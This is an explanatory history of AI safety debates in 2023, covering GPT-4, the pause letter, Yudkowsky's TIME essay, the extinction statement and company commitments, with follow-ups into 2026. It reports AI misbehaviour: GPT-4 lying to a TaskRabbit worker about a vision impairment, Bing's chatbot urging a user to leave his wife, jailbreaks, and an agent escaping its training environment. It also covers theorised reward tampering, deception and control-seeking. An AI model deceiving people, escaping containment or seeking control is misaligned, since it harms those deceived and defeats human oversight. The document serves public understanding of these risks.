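# AI safety in 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

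## GPT-4 and the calls to stop, January to April 2023

During 2023, concern that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spread from a small research community to newspapers, parliaments and company boards. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model then on the market. By the end of the month, more than a thousand people had signed a letter asking the industry not to train anything more powerful for six months. A one-sentence warning about extinction followed in May, and companies made a round of promises in the summer. In the last quarter, the US government issued an executive order, Bletchley Park in England hosted an international summit, and OpenAI briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

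### Language models and the companies behind them

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next at each point becomes a little more probable. They measure its performance by its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Its abilities in fields such as law and chemistry emerge from this training rather than from rules written by programmers, and the developers discover many of them afterwards by testing.

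Researchers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a rough proxy for capability, since loss tends to fall smoothly as compute rises. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. In 2023 only a handful of companies could afford the compute to build one.

A model fresh from this training continues text, but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and the standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the typical steps. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. People also rank several outputs for the same prompt. The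 developers use the rankings to train a "reward model" that predicts which output a person would prefer, then adjust the language model until its outputs score well. OpenAI added a classifier that checked outputs against a written rubric, so that GPT-4 was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. These steps shape the model's outputs without showing developers what goes on inside it. Where the instructions to the human raters are vague, the resulting behaviour can be strange.

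The most important companies in the events of 2023 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its main investor was Microsoft. DeepMind, in London, belonged to Google, which merged it with its Brain research team in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 with safety research as its declared purpose.

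In February the public saw a deployed model behave in ways its makers had not intended. Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers on February 7. The chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft disclosed five weeks later. In long conversations, its output strayed far from search help. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot produced declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. Other users received insults and threats. Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five turns, which kept users from encountering the behaviour but did not explain why it occurred.

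### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. It scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in about the bottom tenth. OpenAI published many such results and a long account of the risks. It withheld the model's size and architecture, hardware, training compute, training method and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety.

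OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, a result that bears on the later argument about whether anyone can foresee what these systems will do. It fitted a curve to the smaller models' losses, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. A 2026 proposal used the same kind of score to limit the pace of the whole industry. Predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its abilities, however. OpenAI could also extrapolate the pass rate on most of a set of programming problems, but it conceded that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

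GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing it. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk, disinformation and international security to red-team the model, or probe it for dangerous abilities and failures. They found that an early version could shorten a non-specialist's research into weapons, in some cases by several hours compared with search engines. However, its longer answers were often vague or wrong, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It could explain some security flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them. OpenAI reported that, after further training, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Users could still get around its refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts crafted for that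 purpose.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test closest to the fear of losing control. It examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC's staff connected the model to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tried it on component tasks, such as phishing a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server or hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. In an episode that became famous, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

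That exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie during a task that people had set up for it, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen, since OpenAI described the examples in its account as cherry-picked. The reassuring result is also limited. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and tests of the released version.

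OpenAI had also worried that releasing GPT-4 might speed up a race and weaken safety standards, and it asked forecasters with good track records what would help. Their answers included delaying the release by another six months. OpenAI published that forecast on the day it released the model.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It made its own request for a six-month pause in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a short open letter dated March 22 and published a week later.

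The Institute argued that AI systems that compete with humans at general tasks can pose profound risks to society, citing academic work and the labs' own admissions. It said that a change of that size needs planning to match, but that there was none, and labs were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It concluded that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the better the grounds for that confidence must be. The case for a pause depends mostly on this rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the builder. A reader who thinks the burden belongs to whoever wants to hold back a useful technology can accept everything in the letter about GPT-4 and still reject its conclusion. On timing, the Institute cited OpenAI's statement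 that independent review before training, and agreed limits on the growth of compute, might at some point become important, and argued that this point had come.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for AI developers to work with policymakers on dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Existing products could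 stay on the market, and most AI research could continue.

Business Insider counted 1,125 names at launch, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. He and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had advised on the text. The letter leaked before its planned release, and in the first days pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute reported 31,810 signatures by August 2026.

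For a class paper, *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories what they wanted from the pause letter. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Many worried less about extinction than about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who declined to answer, so it cannot give proportions for the whole list, but it does show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for the pause itself.

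### Yudkowsky's answer in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for about twenty years, explained in TIME on March 29 that he had declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He was less concerned about AI that competes with humans than about AI smarter than humans, and he thought a lab might cross that line without noticing. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built such a system under conditions anything like those of 2023.

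Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, or about sentient life in general. A powerful AI without that care could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the matter they are made of. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he expected the first serious failure here to kill everyone, so the method would have to work the first time. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from first proposals to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, so a six-month pause would be far too short. He saw no plan at the labs that might shorten the work. OpenAI intended to have future AI systems solve alignment, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

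Yudkowsky's argument depends most on the claim that there is only one try. If weaker systems fail in ways that teach developers how to handle stronger ones, then trial and correction can work to some extent, and Sydney was a useful failure that did little harm. Yudkowsky thought that lessons from systems too weak to kill anyone might not apply to one that can. GPT-4 could not settle the question, and in the op-ed he states the claim more than he argues for it.

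He therefore called for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the big clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for training), track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear exchange.

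The last demand drew most of the reaction. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) came up at a White House press briefing. One commenter on a copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum took the call for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, as a sign that the community needed to reject crude utilitarian reasoning. Others accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, or nuclear first strikes. In notes added to the TIME text on March 30 and 31, he replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that a nuclear-armed country's threat to retaliate should not protect its data centre, and that allies should announce this early to avoid an accidental war. He granted that treaties normally bind only those who sign them,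 and offered Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

### Would a pause have worked?

Some critics thought talk of extinction distracted from harms already under way. There were also practical objections, which apply even if the danger is real.

One problem with the proposed pause was that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed training compute as the measure, so that a pause might cover all runs above some threshold. This was sensible, and lawmakers later used the same measure, but in March 2023 the threshold had no number. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's training compute two weeks earlier, so outsiders could not have verified a pause unless the company first disclosed it.

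Another objection was that rivals might not stop. Bill Gates told Reuters in early April that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and questioned whether every country would agree to it. The Future of Life Institute replied that the pause applied only to the very largest projects, that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The record favours the Institute on the last point, since the first rival models with a good claim to have passed GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, appeared nine and twelve months after it.

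The reply is weaker for companies that are closely matched. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist and signatory, told Struckman and Kupiec that the labs did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. The Institute hoped that a joint public commitment would take the pressure off all of them at once. Another signatory, Peter Reiner, thought the letter at least gave cover to a company that wanted to be careful. The letter could do little more than that without some way to check compliance.

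The Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, and said its central hope was that the competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. It pointed to biologists in the 1970s, who halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference and went on to make great progress. The pause had to be short to reassure people worried about rivals, even though the work required a long one. OpenAI's forecasters partly support the Institute's case, since they expected a six-month delay to slow the race. However, they were judging a delay in releasing a finished model, not a halt in training.

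Yudkowsky's proposal handles each of these problems better individually. Tracking chips would make a halt verifiable, lowering the ceiling on training compute over time would compensate for better algorithms, and the threat of force would deal with countries that stay out. But several great powers would have to be convinced of his forecast before acting on any of this, and in 2023 none was.

### After the letter

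No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed the moratorium. Altman said in mid-April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, though it was still building on GPT-4. Musk, the best-known signatory, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 31 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later after making changes. Anthropic came closest among the leading labs to promising to stop, with a policy that September that called for a pause if safeguards were missing.

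By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, a scale GPT-4 was the first to reach. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began resolving open problems in mathematics.

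Calls to limit AI development continued after the six months proposed in the pause letter. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. More importantly, it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition instead of an end date, which would raise the question of what anyone will have finished by then. This open-ended prohibition is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the 2023 letter, though the statement does not call for airstrikes.

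In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had led the pretraining of GPT-4, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. Under their terms, as summarised in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), labs would agree on ceilings for how far AI may exceed human ability, raise them as safety methods improve, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The first ceiling would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI also disclosed that in September, after an AI agent broke out of its sealed training environment, the company had halted both the training runs and the tests of its strongest models. It said that stopping alone had put it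 at a real competitive disadvantage, and gave protecting cautious labs as one reason for shared rules.

The suggested measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss in GPT-4's scaling curve. This fixes one weakness of the 2023 letter, whose threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4" had no number attached, but it does not fix the other. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

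Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. He doubted the measure because each lab tests on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A cap on the score would also restrain only pretraining, the prediction stage, and labs would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief highlighted his best evidence, which was that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, because the difference between them arose after pretraining. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the problem and raised the possibility of stationing outside evaluators inside the labs.

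## The extinction warnings of May 2023 and the dispute over them

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He was still at Google when it came out, and he did not want to criticise the company or its rivals in public until he had left. He resigned in April, aged 75, after half a century of work on neural networks, the learning systems behind large language models. For that work he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. On May 1 The New York Times published an interview in which he told Cade Metz that part of him now regretted his work.

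Hinton had changed his mind about how soon machines might become smarter than people. He told Metz that he used to think it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. He did not believe it had happened yet. He told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted, that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person but reasoned less well, and he expected its reasoning to improve quickly.

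Hinton revised his dates because he had come to suspect that computer models learn better than brains, the opposite of what he had long assumed. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported the reasons he gave at a conference that week. Models like GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet he estimated that they know about a thousand times as much as a person. Developers can also run many identical copies of a model and share what each copy learns with all the others, while people have to teach one another slowly, in words.

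He feared what would happen once developers let such systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards an assigned goal. More control helps with almost any goal, so he expected a capable system to seek it. A system that had read everything people have written about manipulation could also manipulate people into acting for it, without acting directly itself.

Hinton was less sure what to do about this. He told Metz that scientists should not scale the systems up further until they knew whether they could control them. At the conference he called it naive to expect anyone to stop, because companies and countries compete. He did find it hopeful that rivals had a reason to cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for everybody.

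### Bengio's argument

When Hinton resigned, Bengio was well on the way to sharing his view, though AI Business, in *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, still listed him with LeCun as not quite agreeing with Hinton. Bengio had read Stuart Russell's arguments about losing control in 2019 and accepted the reasoning, but human-level AI seemed so distant that he carried on as before. He recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, probably without any new design principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

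In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio set out the danger as a chain of hypotheses and claims in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He started from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person does. He argued that such a computer would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read most of the internet. Developers already knew how to train systems to pursue goals, by reinforcement learning. From these claims he concluded that someone could build a superintelligence that pursues goals on its own.

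Such a system would work out its own subgoals, and understanding and controlling its environment is a useful subgoal for many purposes. If its goals do not guarantee human well-being, people may become its competitors or obstacles. Bengio gives the example of an AI asked to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of the population, because the instructions did not spell out what counts as harm and people are the main obstacle to the task.

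After arguing that a dangerous system could exist, Bengio describes how one might come about. Someone full of hatred might build it on purpose once the method is public. A company or an army might build it by accident, having found that more autonomous systems beat less autonomous ones. A system might also learn to tamper with its own reward signal (researchers call this "wireheading") and then put maintaining that reward above any rule its makers gave it. Finally, competition among developers could work like natural selection, favouring systems that are more autonomous and better at deceiving people.

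In June he offered a way to put numbers on the argument. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all assuming no major change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, developers know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately directs it towards catastrophe.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
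- D: existing defences protect us anyway.

The approximate risk is then A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D). If A, B and C are each 50% and D is 80%, the risk is 7.5%. If D is 99%, it falls below 0.4%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they may not be, but it shows how much the risk depends on defence. An optimist can accept nearly all of Bengio's argument and still expect other AI systems to stop a rogue one. Bengio agrees that they could help, but answers that defenders would first need AI they can trust, and that one developer might suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

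### The statement of May 30

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its warning on May 30. The full text is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. He said in Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He also wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of "doomers" were worried, since many people in the industry had told him of their fears in private.

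More than 350 people signed at the start, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, the standard AI textbook's authors and professors from Chinese universities. The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, and so avoided the prank signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face on the list either.

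Signatories agreed that reducing this risk deserves the kind of effort that governments give to pandemics and nuclear war. The headline of the Center's press release made a stronger claim that they had not signed, that the risk itself is "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement gives no probability, so a researcher who puts extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both endorse it. It describes no mechanism, so it covers both a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and a system that escapes control. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it also leaves out how to reduce the risk and who should be responsible. That last omission helps explain the signatures, because the heads of three labs could sign and go on training larger models, which the pause letter would have forbidden.

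### Is the risk too speculative?

LeCun replied on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make such an AI safe until researchers had a basic design for one even as capable as a dog. In June he told the BBC that asking how to make AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He expected engineers to solve the problem once they had something to work on, and said that people would not build a system that turned out to be unsafe. He also thought that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines, since intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

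Bengio admitted that he used to think this way about timing. He argued that the field was well past the stage of the Wright brothers, with 100 million people using ChatGPT, and that governments take years to put rules in place. He distinguished unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones, and argued that if a danger is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, the sensible response is to investigate the details. He also argued that a machine needs no instinct for power to seek control if control is a useful subgoal. On whether people would refrain from building unsafe systems, he pointed to the physicists who carried out the first atomic test in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

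LeCun's point about distance has held up poorly, given that models were resolving open problems in mathematics by 2026. Whether he was right about motives is still unresolved. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's sealed training environment in September 2026 is a small example of what Bengio described, but it is far from a system that people cannot stop.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project in California, ran the largest survey of expert opinion, which Grace and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The project wrote to everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, about 15%, answered. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question,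 between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

These results support Hendrycks on one point, that worry extends far beyond a handful of people, but they are poor evidence about the size of the risk. When the researchers asked a different group specifically about extinction or disempowerment through failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Skill at building AI also does not guarantee skill at forecasting its effects, and the people who answered may have been more worried than those who did not.

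The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other threats. They made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster ended with a forecast of a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist with 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of debate did little to close the gap, so the disagreement probably did not arise because one side hadn't heard the other's case.

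In 2025 the Institute checked the forecasts that had already come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. These results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the extent that it depended on slow progress. They do not establish the specialists' 3% estimate, because accuracy on the short-term questions was not related to forecasters' views on extinction.

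### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Other critics worried less about whether the forecasts were right than about the existing harms they distracted from. The Future of Life Institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, to support its pause letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

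An article in Scientific American made the same objection to the May statement, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers.

Part of the objection is that attention is limited, so worry about extinction leaves less for everything else. Bengio replied that people don't ignore future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts, and that audits and oversight would help with both present and future harms. He also thought the alarm about extinction had done more than any earlier effort to get governments to start acting on present harms.

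Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about bias, misinformation or jobs, and people in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in public concern. The experiments do not show whether legislators, editors and funders, whose time or money is fixed, make such a trade-off.

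The other claim is that warning about rogue machines draws attention away from whoever chose to deploy them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traced the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The experiments do not test this claim, and Bengio's reply only partly answers it, because company decisions play a large part in his scenarios but the sentence he signed does not mention companies.

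### Do they serve the companies?

On May 16, two weeks before the statement, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Asked for specific reforms, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman suggested setting the licensing threshold by training compute or, preferably, by dangerous abilities such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects to stay below the threshold.

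Many observers thought a market leader was asking for regulation that would protect it from competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that Facebook had also called for regulation and then gained a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that doomsaying served as marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful.

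Altman's exemption for small firms addresses part of this concern, but a well-funded newcomer would still need a licence from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, so the established companies disagreed. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI with no stake in its success, backed both an agency and safety reviews before wide release. Altman did not dwell on extinction. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and guessed that he had meant the effect on jobs, which Altman then discussed.

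The self-interest theory also fits Altman better than it fits the other signatories. Hinton gave up his job to speak, and more than 100 professors signed. A company's motive is a reason to look hard at its proposals, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. The critics had a point about the proposals. DW noted that Altman threatened that same month to withdraw from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then softened the threat. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for licences two years earlier.

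### Where the two sides stand in 2026

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and that December he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. He and Bengio signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which goes much further than the May 2023 statement by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

Bengio has also turned to a technical remedy. In 2023 he suggested that the safest AI would have no goals and would only try to understand the world, though he conceded that anyone could wrap such a system in a program that acts on its answers. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes using these "Scientist AIs" as monitors and guardrails for systems that do act. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build them, and said in January 2026 that the work had made him considerably more optimistic.

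LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, because he does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical for reasons that depend less on the models' limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that people and organisations take decades to absorb a powerful technology, which gives them time to decide how much control to hand over. They would focus on resilience, which amounts to raising D in Bengio's formula, and they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers because that concentrates power. They expect firms that deploy unreliable systems in critical work to suffer for it, and so to keep people in charge, whereas Bengio expects competition to push firms to hand over control.

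## What AI companies promised, July to September 2023

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement without promising anything specific, but their companies made promises over the next four months. In July seven companies gave the White House a list of commitments, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence. In September Anthropic said it would stop developing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. These were all voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. Their value depends on how precisely each company worded its promise and whether outsiders could check it.

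### The White House commitments

On July 21 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House grouped the commitments under three headings:

- Safety: red-team models internally and with outsiders, for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own; share information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards with governments and other companies.
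- Security: protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone who steals them can run) from hackers and insiders; reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
- Trust: develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images; publish what models can and cannot do; research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy; apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

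The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The promises outlasted the executive order issued that October.

The promises the companies made in July applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, a group that included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. They therefore did not cover GPT-4, or any new model that was no better than GPT-4. That limit would have exempted most of the models the September group was likely to build. For the second round, the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

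Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

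These scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences against theft has a reason not to describe them. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score does not prove good conduct either, since the companies supplied all the evidence, and nobody knows what they would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them and much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as keeping them. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Amazon and Meta had joined by the time of the study, and the six members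 received the six highest scores.

The White House returned to voluntary promises three years later. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four layers of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Outside evaluators would fill the largest gap in the 2023 commitments if companies give them real access, but the accord still sets no penalty for breaking it.

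### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research. The company said it had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI or prevent it from going rogue. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

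The team started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's best-known paper, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. If developers reward whatever the raters approve, they may train the model to write code that looks right to them.

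OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on large amounts of compute to work out how to align stronger systems. It would first need a training method that did not depend on people judging every output correctly. Next it would look for ways to verify the resulting model, including automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside it. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks could detect them.

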